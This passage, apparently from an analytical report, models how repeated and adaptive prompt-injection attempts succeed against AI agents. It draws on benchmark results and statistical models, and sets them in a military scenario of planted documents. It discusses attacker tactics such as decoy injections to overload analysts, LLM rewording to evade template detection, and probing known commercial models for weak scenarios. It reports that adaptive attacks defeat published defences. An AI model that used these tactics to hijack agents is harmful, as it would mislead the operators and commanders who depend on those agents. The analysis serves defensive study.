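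**p / (p + (1 − p)d)**

In the table, p is 1 percent. The last column applies the same race to the attacker who gets 50 attempts from the planted documents.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | Attacker's chance with unlimited attempts | Average attempts before the race ends | Attacker's chance within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 | 38.6% |
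| 1% | 50% | 50 | 31.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 9 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 2 | 2.0% |

When d equals p, the attacker is about as likely to succeed first as to be detected first. When both are small, the attacker's odds of succeeding first are roughly p to d, so making detection ten times more likely helps the defender about as much as making the model ten times harder to fool. With a 10 percent chance of detection per attempt, the campaign lasts only nine attempts on average, so the size of the attacker's stockpile hardly matters.

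A d of 10 percent is harder to reach than it may sound, because after a detector flags an injection, somebody also has to believe the warning and stop the attacker from trying again. Suppose an injection probe, a detector that inspects incoming material before the agent acts on it, flags half of the failed attempts. Suppose also that analysts investigate one warning in five, and that one investigation in ten finds and removes the rest of the attacker's material. Then d is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 percent, and an attacker with unlimited attempts has even odds of succeeding before being stopped.

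Analysts ignore warnings mostly because so many are false. Khodayari and colleagues began with 31,206 passages that matched typical wording for an injection, and about half were harmless. Google found that most matches in a simple search were harmless, often because the page was an article about prompt injection. Captured supply records are less likely to discuss prompt injection, so false alarms may be rarer there.

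The attacker can compensate with decoys, since hundreds of crude injections would keep analysts busy while a good one goes through. The prank ship names also made work for people without fooling anyone. Arsenio Longo, whose company monitors shipping, told Seatrade Maritime News that people still had to check, filter and explain every anomaly.

### Would a real attacker get this far?

Anthropic makes the best case against taking large numbers of attempts at face value. In its coding and computer-use tests, the attacker practised on the same scenarios it was later scored on and had many attempts at each. Anthropic calls this "deliberately permissive" and points out that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know how the target has set up its agent and each repeated attempt makes detection more likely.

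An attacker who doesn't know the target's setup has a lower p but no fewer attempts. They have to guess which model the target uses, what its tools do and what its operators told it, so many of their attempts will use instructions that could never have worked. This could be a large handicap if they want the agent to call a particular tool. But they need to know very little to get a depot left out of a summary, because almost any agent that reads documents can write a summary. The Pentagon has also announced which commercial models are on its main portal, so an attacker can test injections on those first.

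The risk of detection limits repeated attempts against a company more than against an army. A company that finds a malicious email can block the sender, report the account and warn other customers, and a criminal may decide to pick an easier target. In a war, the injection may be on a sheet of paper left in an abandoned command post. The army then has no account to ban, and the people who left the paper are already its enemies, so detection is less likely to deter them.

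The attacker can also replace sources. Suppose d is 10 percent, but catching an attempt ends only the attempts from that source, such as one laptop or one website. A single source with unlimited attempts has a 9 percent chance of success, and ten unconnected sources together have a 62 percent chance. Even if the defender catches every failure and discards its source at once, each source gets one attempt, and 69 sources give the attacker even odds. To end a campaign, the defender has to find what the sources have in common.

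GPS spoofing suggests that hostile transmissions can continue for a long time. Detecting a false signal doesn't stop the transmitter if it is on someone else's territory. Raymaker and colleagues found spoofing in the Red Sea in January 2025 at the place where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground that May after a spoofing incident. They also found persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 war.

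However, a deceiver needs something genuine to hide fakes among. *Stats Snacks*, from the International Union of Marine Insurance, tracks ships that faked voyages to disguise Iranian oil as Iraqi. They made between 45 and 78 such voyages a month until March 2026, when the war stopped nearly all tanker traffic in the Gulf and the number fell to six. It then recovered to only 20 to 26 a month. Similarly, an enemy can hide 10,000 planted files much better among 65 million files than among 20,000.

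Copying injections also makes them easier to find. If most come from a few templates, as they do on the web, a defender who recognises one can search for the rest and remove hundreds together. That would push d well above the 1 percent in the earlier example. An attacker can avoid this by having a language model reword each copy, but some of the new wordings will work less well.

An army expects hostile content from its enemy, which helps both sides. The attacker loses little if one injected paragraph is discovered, because the two sides are already at war and the discovery won't cause a diplomatic crisis. But the defender has good reason to treat captured files as dangerous from the start, whereas an office worker has no particular reason to distrust a marketing email.

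The defender can always end a campaign by stopping agents from reading the channel. But with a million new files a day and too few analysts, many files would then go unread, and that would satisfy some attackers.

Anthropic's objection seems right for email to an office with a competent security team, where a campaign of hundreds of similar attempts would probably fail early. The objection is much weaker for captured files, enemy radio traffic and the open web, where the defender can find an injection and still be unable to reach whoever made it.

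### Attacking without seeing the result

The attacker also has trouble finding out whether an attempt worked. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could see how the agent responded, but someone who leaves a flash drive in a tunnel usually doesn't learn what happened to it.

Suppose the enemy who planted the documents thinks there is a 39 percent chance that an agent has left the supply depot out of its report. A month passes and nobody bombs the depot. If the chance of a month without bombing was 95 percent with the depot missing from the report and 50 percent with it listed, the enemy should now put the chance that the attack worked at 55 percent. The other side may simply have had bad weather or better targets, so this is weak evidence for deciding to move more ammunition into the depot.

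Some goals make it easier for the attacker to tell whether an injection worked. If the injected instruction is to report a minefield on a certain road, the attacker may see convoys start taking another route. An attacker who tells the model to send a file to an outside address knows the injection worked when the file arrives, but a classified network with no outside connection would block the transfer.

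Without feedback, an attacker has a harder time learning from failures. The campaign can also be easier to catch, because an attacker who doesn't know that the third document worked will keep planting more. But the depot is missing from the report whether or not the attacker knows it, so one who only wants to do damage can send everything and never check. An attacker who has to time an operation around the result needs another source of information, such as a spy or a drone over the road.

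## Measured success rates and why attempts are not independent

Repeated attempts succeed more often than single ones, but usually not as often as the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n predicts. The gap was large for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Gray Swan attacked it with strong injections and measured how often an attacker got through within one, ten and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results, shown here beside the formula's predictions:

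| Attempts | Measured success | Formula, with p at 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula predicts success rates fairly well over the first ten attempts but poorly over the first 100. According to the formula, an attacker should have reached a 63 percent success rate after about 21 attempts. Attacks still succeeded less often against Opus 4.5 than against rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, where success rates went as high as 92 percent.

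The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The technology news site VentureBeat reports tests in which the model operated a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. At 17.8 percent per attempt, the formula gives a success rate above 78.6 percent by the eighth attempt, and a chance of less than one in a quadrillion that all 200 attempts fail.

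Bad luck for the attacker can't explain a gap of that size. Anthropic's later screen tests use 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6 percent. If the February test also used 14, the attacker failed in all 200 attempts in each of three scenarios and succeeded at least once in each of the other 11. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without extra safeguards.

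### The Gray Swan benchmark

Developers keep replacing these tests, which makes it hard to follow progress from one model to the next. In July 2026, according to TechFeed, Anthropic retired the benchmark it had used for Opus 4.5 because attacks on Claude models had almost stopped working in it. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had also reached the limit of the commonly used robustness tests.

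The replacement is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Its attacks come from public competitions like the one described earlier, in which 464 people attacked 13 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5 percent. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that transferred well from one model to another. The benchmark replays them in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and screen-based computer use. The attacker's goals include stealing private data, destroying data, taking over a system and making payments.

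The choice of attacks raises the measured rate in one way and lowers it in another. Gray Swan kept only attacks that had already worked on several models, so they are better than a careless attacker's. But nobody wrote them for the model being tested. Anthropic excludes any model that the competitors had targeted from its comparison, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. The benchmark therefore ranks new models fairly against old attacks, but it probably understates the success rate of an attacker who studies the new model first.

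Gray Swan ran the September 2026 version on three recent Claude models, without safeguards specific to prompt injection:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Formula at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Fable 5.1 appears to follow the formula exactly, but five successes are too few to establish whether attempts are independent. The table uses its unrounded rate of five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07 percent. If Gray Swan divided the runs evenly among the 37 scenarios and all five successes came from a single scenario, the success rate after 15 attempts would still be about 0.9 percent. At such low rates, it takes far more than 15 attempts to distinguish independent attempts from dependent ones.

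The 1.0 percent average also combines very different kinds of work. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 percent of the time in screen-based scenarios, 0.3 percent in coding and 0.0 percent in tool use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on the benchmark was also in screen-based computer use. Attacks could therefore succeed at quite different rates against an agent that reads scanned documents through a text tool and one that clicks through an old logistics program, even if both use the same model.

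Other companies' models did worse. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was compromised within 15 attempts 9.2 percent of the time, and most were between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published these numbers, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan accessed the other companies' models through their public services, so those models may have had extra safeguards.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and The Decoder gives success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 2.8 percent for Fable 5. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rates for these two models were higher, at 4.8 and 6.5 percent. On the September version, Fable 5.1's rate is almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing it with Opus 5's July rate would make the reduction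 look like only a half.

According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was released three weeks after Fable 5.1 and tied with it for the lowest rate on the benchmark. But Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to obey malicious instructions in text that a user had pasted into the prompt. A staff officer who copies a paragraph from a captured letter into a chat window would be taking that risk. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, in November, so these results describe the previous generation.

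OpenAI's newer results are less informative about persistence. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 percent for resisting indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The formula turns the remaining 2.87 percent into a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but a single score can't show how far below that the real figure would be. When VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in spring 2026, only Anthropic reported results by number of attempts. OpenAI gave one score, and Google had published no injection test. The best available clue about Google's latest models is a security vendor's claim about its own benchmark. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.

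### Why the average rate overstates the risk to one target

The formula uses a single p, but p varies between scenarios. Suppose an agent has two jobs. Injections never work when it sorts supply invoices, and they work 10 percent of the time when it summarises captured letters. A tester who attacks both jobs equally would report an average p of 5 percent. For ten attempts on one job, the formula gives a 40 percent chance of at least one success. The real chance is zero for the invoices and 65 percent for the letters, which averages 33 percent. After 100 attempts, the formula gives 99 percent, while the real average is about 50 percent, its maximum.

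The formula's estimate is too high because repeat successes raise the average rate without breaking anything new. Each time an attacker hijacks the agent through the letters again, the measured p rises, but the invoices are as safe as before.

Any mixture of easy and hard scenarios has this effect. With two attempts, the chance that both fail, averaged over scenarios, is

**average of (1 − p)² = (1 − average p)² + variance of p**

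The variance can't be negative, so the chance of surviving both attempts is never lower than the formula gives, and it is higher whenever scenarios differ. For the two jobs, the formula gives 0.95², or 90.25 percent. The variance adds 0.25 points, so the true average is 90.5 percent. The same holds for more attempts because (1 − p)^n is a curve that bends upwards as p changes, and the average height of such a curve is at least its height at the average p (Jensen's inequality).

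Attempts can therefore be independent when the agent's job is known but not when it is unknown. If the attacker knows the agent is summarising letters, each attempt has a 10 percent chance of working, regardless of what happened before. If the attacker doesn't know which job the agent is doing, every failure is evidence that it is sorting invoices. After ten failures, the probability that it is sorting invoices has risen from 50 to 74 percent, and the chance that the next attempt works has dropped from 5 to 2.6 percent.

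A simple mixture like this fits the Opus 4.5 results surprisingly well. Suppose each attempt succeeds 7.5 percent of the time against 63 percent of the targets, and never against the rest. The predicted success rates are then 4.7 percent after one attempt, 34.1 after ten and 63.0 after 100, compared with measured rates of 4.7, 33.6 and 63. Fitting two parameters to three measurements leaves only one real check, and actual targets surely vary more than the model assumes. Still, the fit suggests that an attacker with 1,000 attempts wouldn't have succeeded against many more targets than one with 100.

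### A coding test with 200 attempts per scenario

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, provides a better look at repetition because it makes many attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Shade therefore learned nothing from the models under test. (A stronger version, which broke nearly every scenario, belongs with attackers who improve.)

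Prompt injection succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, with step-by-step reasoning on, in 0.3 percent of the 8,000 attempts, or about 24 times. If every scenario had the same 0.3 percent rate, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.997^200, or 45 percent, and about 18 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one. Only seven did, or 17.5 percent. Those seven averaged three or four successes each.

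Anthropic also ran the attacks with its injection probes switched on. The next table compares the number of broken scenarios with the number the formula predicts from each average rate, for models with reasoning on:

| Model | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken (formula) | Scenarios broken (measured) | Success per attempt, with probes | Formula, with probes | Measured, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
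| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 | 31 | 2.05% | 39 | 18 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 40 | 31 | 2.42% | 40 | 20 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 | 27 | 0.39% | 22 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 | 7 | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |

The formula's prediction is too high in every row, with and without probes. Sonnet 5 is the clearest example because it answered every request itself. If a safety filter flags a request as possibly involving hacking or biology, Anthropic's system can send it to an older model. As a result, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the valid requests meant for Fable 5.1, so the 9.26 percent mostly measures Opus 4.8. None of the attacks worked in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the filter determined which requests those were, so they may not have been typical.

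Probes help less as attempts accumulate. For Opus 5, they cut the success rate per attempt to about a seventh, from 2.68 to 0.39 percent, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 27 to 11. With reasoning off, 16 attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 with probes and 12 without, but small differences between the lowest rates mean little.

Probes helped less in the screen-based tests, where Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, and the probes changed neither rate. For Sonnet 5, the probes cut the attack success rate from 2.25 to 1.46 percent, but attacks still succeeded in four of the 14 scenarios. Results were better for browser agents, where no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded with probes and a second filter on the model's actions in place.

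All five successful attacks against Opus 5 occurred in the same one of the 14 scenarios. If each had been equally likely to occur in any scenario, the chance of this would be about one in 38,000. The success rate was 2.5 percent in that scenario and zero in the other 13, for an average of 0.18 percent across all 14.

### The beta-binomial model

Scenarios rarely divide neatly into weak and immune. Statisticians often model this variation with a beta distribution, a curve for values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Each scenario has its own p, drawn from this distribution, and the average p is a / (a + b). When a is well below 1, most scenarios have a p very close to zero and a few have a much higher one.

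Within a scenario, attempts are independent at that scenario's own rate. The number of successes in n attempts then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, and the chance that all n fail is a product with one factor per attempt:

**b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)**

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier attempts failed. The factors gradually rise towards 1 because a long run of failures is evidence that the scenario is hard.

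For Sonnet 5 in the coding test, values of about 0.1 for a and 33 for b fit both measurements. The average p, which is also the chance that the first attempt succeeds, is 0.1/33.1, or 0.3 percent. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 18 percent. After 200 failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls to 0.1/233.1, or 0.04 percent.

A two-group mixture like the one for Opus 4.5 fits the same measurements. In it, about 18 percent of scenarios fall at 1.65 percent per attempt and the rest never do. The table extends both models and the simple formula beyond the 200 attempts that Gray Swan made:

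| Attempts per scenario | Simple formula | Beta-binomial | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 26% | 13% | 15% |
| 200 | 45% | 18% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 29% | 18% |
| 10,000 | >99.99% | 44% | 18% |

The beta-binomial curve rises very slowly. An attacker needs 231 attempts under the simple formula, but about 33,000 under the beta-binomial, for a 50% chance of success against a randomly chosen scenario. When the number of attempts is already large, multiplying it by ten lowers the chance that every attempt fails by only about a fifth.

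The 44 percent figure is weakly supported because the two mixtures match up to 200 attempts, where the measurements stop, and then diverge. Other assumptions would widen the gap. Suppose the 33 unbroken scenarios each had a success rate of one in 10,000. Gray Swan's 6,600 attempts at them would have produced less than one success on average, so the test would probably have found none. Yet 10,000 attempts at each would break 63 percent of them and bring the total to about 70 percent. The measurements are compatible with anything from 18 to 70 percent, because the result depends on the shape of the curve near zero, and a test with 200 attempts reveals almost nothing about that.

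The Opus 4.5 results are a reason to doubt the beta curve. With a and b chosen to match the results after one and 100 attempts, the curve gives about 27 percent after ten, well below the measured 33.6 percent. The two-group mixture came much closer. But Opus 4.5 was a different model facing different attacks, so its results don't show which curve fits Sonnet 5 better.

### Research on repeated sampling

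The same slow climb appears when language models try a problem many times and one correct answer counts as solving it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this for mathematics problems and jailbreaks. On any single problem, the chance of continued failure shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the simple formula predicts. Averaged over many problems, it shrank much more slowly, following a power law. The paper attributes the difference to a small share of problems with extremely low success rates, which continue to produce occasional successes long after the easy ones are solved.

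*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the jailbreak paper mentioned earlier, fits the beta distribution to 100 attempts per prompt and predicts the success rate within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of under two percentage points. That is encouraging for a tenfold extrapolation, but going from 200 attempts to 10,000 is a fiftyfold extrapolation from a much lower starting rate.

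Both the beta-binomial model and the two-group mixture assume that attempts within one scenario are independent. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, a summarising task with an injected instruction to call a tool, and ran each of 174 prompts twice. If the two runs of a prompt were independent, the ratio of observed to expected variation would be 1. They measured 1.24, so repeated attempts were close to independent, but not fully.

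The small remaining dependence between attempts matters if the attacker keeps resending the same prompt. The most effective type of injection, which told the model that the document's owner required the action, worked half the time, while a fake urgent system notice worked in only 4 percent of runs. Aljumaily and colleagues estimate that at least one of ten attempts with the most effective type would succeed 99.6 percent of the time, or 93.6 percent if the attacker sends the same prompt ten times. The rate is lower with a repeated prompt because the attacker may have picked a poor one, much as some scenarios are harder to attack than others.

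This is weak evidence about the models a military would use. Qwen2.5-1.5B is tiny by current standards, each combination of wording and safeguard had only 24 runs, and the researchers didn't keep the raw log. Also, attempts that are nearly independent at a success rate of 50 percent may not be at 0.1 percent.

Their larger experiment, with 13 tasks, shows how cumulative success can level off even if attempts within a task are independent. They measured a success rate for each task, then applied the simple formula to each one to calculate the rate within ten attempts. With a warning in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the best type of attack succeeded 77 percent of the time on one attempt and 85 percent within ten, because it never succeeded on two of the tasks. Applying the formula to the average rate instead would give more than 99.99 percent within ten. When a separate program checked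 the details of each tool call before allowing it, the rate was 23 percent for both one attempt and ten, because the attack always succeeded on three tasks and never on the other ten.

### How an attacker can use the variation

Variation mostly helps a defender who has one fixed task to protect. If the task is no weaker than average and the attacker doesn't improve, the simple formula gives an upper limit on the expected risk. A headquarters that uses the formula to set its limits, as in the earlier example of 1,000 injected instructions, will therefore err on the safe side.

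It will err on the dangerous side if the attacker can choose where to attack. Take 200 attempts against Sonnet 5 in the coding test, and assume for simplicity that the seven scenarios that fell were equally weak, at 1.7 percent per attempt, and that the other 33 were immune. The attacker's chance of at least one success depends on how they use the attempts:

- 200 attempts at one scenario chosen at random: 17 percent.
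- Five attempts at each of the 40 scenarios: 45 percent.
- 200 attempts at one scenario known to be weak: 97 percent.

Spreading the attempts across scenarios raises the chance of success back to the 45 percent that the simple formula predicted. More generally, when an attacker spreads independent attempts evenly over all the scenarios and needs only one success, the chance of getting it is at least what the formula gives for the average p, because the attacker no longer risks using every attempt on an immune target.

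How widely an attacker can spread attempts across different sources depends on the goal. An attacker who wants any secret from a headquarters can plant injections in invoices, letters, emails and web pages and wait for one to work. But to get a particular depot left out of a particular summary, the attacker can use only sources that feed into that summary, though they can still vary the wording and the kind of document.

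An attacker gains most by finding the weak scenario in advance, for example by practising on the same commercial model. In the screen-based test of Opus 5, an attacker would need about 388 attempts for even odds of at least one success at the average rate of 0.18 percent, but only 28 in the one scenario where attacks succeeded, at 2.5 percent. The higher rate rests on only five successes and could easily be off by a factor of two, but a defender who planned around the average would still greatly overestimate how many attempts the attacker needs.

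## Attackers who improve between attempts

The calculations so far gave every attempt on a given target the same chance of success. An attacker who rewrites an injection after each failure could do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. If p₁ is the success rate of the first attempt, p₂ of the second and so on, the cumulative success probability is:

**1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

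Suppose two attackers both start with a 0.5 percent success rate per attempt. One stays at that rate, while the other doubles it every 20 attempts, reaching 1 percent on the 21st attempt and 8 percent on the 81st.

| Attempts so far | Improving attacker's latest rate | Chance of at least one success, improving | Chance of at least one success, constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
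| 40 | 1% | 26% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 51% | 26% |
| 80 | 4% | 78% | 33% |
| 100 | 8% | 96% | 39% |

The improving attacker has a 50 percent chance of at least one success after 60 attempts and a 95 percent chance after 98. The attacker who doesn't improve needs 139 and 598 attempts to reach the same odds. A tester who stopped after 20 attempts couldn't tell the two attackers apart.

This version of the formula works even if attempts aren't independent, provided each p is the chance of success given that all earlier attempts failed. The attacker's learning raises p, but a target that has survived many attempts is probably a hard one, which lowers p, as in the beta-binomial model.

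### Revising injections found on the web

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by revising an injection. They work at Purdue University and at Perplexity, which runs a browser agent. Most of their injections came from live web pages that a browser agent had read. They tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each. The first attempt used the original injection word for word. If it failed, one language model analyzed the agent's actions and another rewrote the injection. The researchers then reset the test environment and tried again, up to 64 times. The rewriter could change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

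The last column below applies the simple formula to the original success rate over 64 attempts.

| Model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts, revised | Formula, without improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 93% |
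| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 32% |

Because tasks differ in difficulty, the formula gives an upper limit on what an attacker could expect from repeating the original injections. The results for GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 are far above that limit, so the revisions must have raised p. Sonnet 5's result is well below it, and its total alone can't show how much the revisions helped.

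For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Chen and colleagues also give the success rate within eight attempts, with and without a detector that checks each page before the agent reads it. From these figures one can work out the average chance that an attempt succeeded on a task that had survived until then:

| Attempts | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 2 to 8 | 19.5% | 12.2% |
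| 9 to 64 | 2.1% | 1.6% |

Without the detector, an attempt's chance of success rose about fivefold as the injections improved, then dropped because mostly hard tasks were left. The detector blocked 95 percent of pages containing the original injections, but the attacker soon found wordings that it missed. Within 64 attempts, attacks succeeded on 84 percent of tasks with the detector and 94 percent without it.

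Attacks also succeeded more often when they only had to change the agent's answer than when they had to change something in an application, such as a file or a message. The success rates were 41 and 8 percent of tasks against Sonnet 5, and 81 and 29 percent against GPT-5.5. Making the agent leave a supply depot out of a summary is the easier kind of attack, because it changes only the answer.

### Learning with the number of attempts held fixed

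An attacker who revises injections usually gets more attempts as well as better ones, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports an experiment that separates them. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker keeps a record of earlier rounds, while the defender starts each round with no memory of them, like an agent that opens every document in a new session.

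Three models each played both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 contests. In the first round, attacks never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 and succeeded 1 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, the rates had risen to 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 percent, respectively, and they were still rising when the contests ended. Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures, from 8.3 to 19.0 percent, in their abstract for ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the work.

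Jain and colleagues then compared two attackers in three scenarios, allowing each 15 attempts per contest. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's responses won 13 of 36 contests, while the one without that history won none of 36. The samples are small, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. In these scenarios, repeated attempts helped an attacker very little unless it could learn from them.

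A defender can also benefit from seeing earlier attempts. In another experiment, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defending model started fresh each round, and in 17 of 54 when it could see the earlier rounds. Wiping an agent's memory after each document stops malicious instructions from persisting, but it also removes the evidence that someone tried to inject them. The models in this benchmark only wrote text, with no working tools, so the result may not fully apply to agents that take actions.

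### What people manage

In the *LLMail-Inject* contest, people revised the attacks. Teams that eventually succeeded averaged 159 submissions before beating a detector that looks for changes in a model's internal activations, compared with 89 for the text classifier and 506 for the language model acting as a judge.

Fewer than 1 percent of the 370,724 submissions in the main phase succeeded, but many teams eventually got through. In one level, the attacker had to steal a figure from another email. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60 percent of the teams that tried eventually beat the classifier, 44 percent beat the activation detector and 32 percent beat the judge. When the organisers combined all the defences, 17 percent of teams still succeeded.

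Only 4 percent of the emails that the defences missed made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 19 percent of those they flagged. The injections that worked best on the assistant were apparently also the easiest to detect, so an attacker who has to evade a detector and manipulate the assistant must compromise between the two.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers usually test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and design a new attack. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

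One of the 12 defenses was Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate the user's task from untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1 percent of the time, but an automated search that kept rewriting the attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the search raised the success rate from 2 to 96 percent. A detector called PIGuard did better than most, but 71 percent of attacks still succeeded.

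Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail at all, so they gave their attackers large computing budgets. Their percentages are therefore closer to cumulative probabilities than to p. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every scenario. Automated attackers have improved a good deal since these 2025 results.

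### Two versions of the same attacker

Anthropic also reports results for a newer version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table compares the two versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with reasoning and injection probes switched on.

| Model | Success per attempt, older Shade | Success per attempt, newer Shade | Scenarios broken, older | Scenarios broken, newer |
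|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 15.76% | 5 | 35 |
| Opus 5 | 0.39% | 18.21% | 11 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 12.80% | 18 | 36 |
| Fable 5 | 2.42% | 34.09% | 20 | 39 |

The success rate per attempt against Opus 5 rose 47-fold because the attacker changed. An attacker would need 178 independent attempts for even odds of a success at the older average rate, but only four at the newer one. Without probes, the newer Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 91 percent of attempts.

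The ranking of the models also changed. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate against the older attacker, and Fable 5.1 had the lowest against the newer one, so a buyer choosing by lowest rate would have picked a different model depending on which attacker was used.

The Fable figures are again hard to interpret because Anthropic's safety filter passed many of the requests to Claude Opus 4.8. In the newer test without probes, 57 percent of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, all of them on requests that Opus 4.8 answered. The filter sent Opus 4.8 about 64 percent of the requests, so attacks succeeded on nearly 90 percent of those. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

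Fable 5.1's overall rate therefore depends largely on how often the filter steps in. If Opus 4.8 had answered 95 percent of the requests, as in the older test, and had been just as vulnerable, the overall rate would have been about 84 percent instead of 57. Fable 5 also used the fallback, but some successful attacks were against Fable 5 itself. Anyone planning to use such a product needs the attack success rate for the whole system, including any model that may answer in place of the advertised one.

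### A success rate belongs to an attacker and a defence

A measured p therefore describes a particular attacker against a particular defence, not the model alone. Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* shows this most directly because it tests several attackers against the same defenders. In each test, 16 copies of the attacking model searched for an injection together, sharing notes and a leaderboard of the best attempts so far. The goal was always to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutoring session. The table shows how many of 100 scenarios each attacker broke within 150 tries per scenario.

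| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Gemini 4 Argon would have looked immune if Google had used only the three Flash models as attackers. When Argon itself was the attacker, with a full budget of 320 tries, attacks succeeded in 34 of the 100 scenarios. Google ran these tests without the separate safeguards that surround Gemini in its products.

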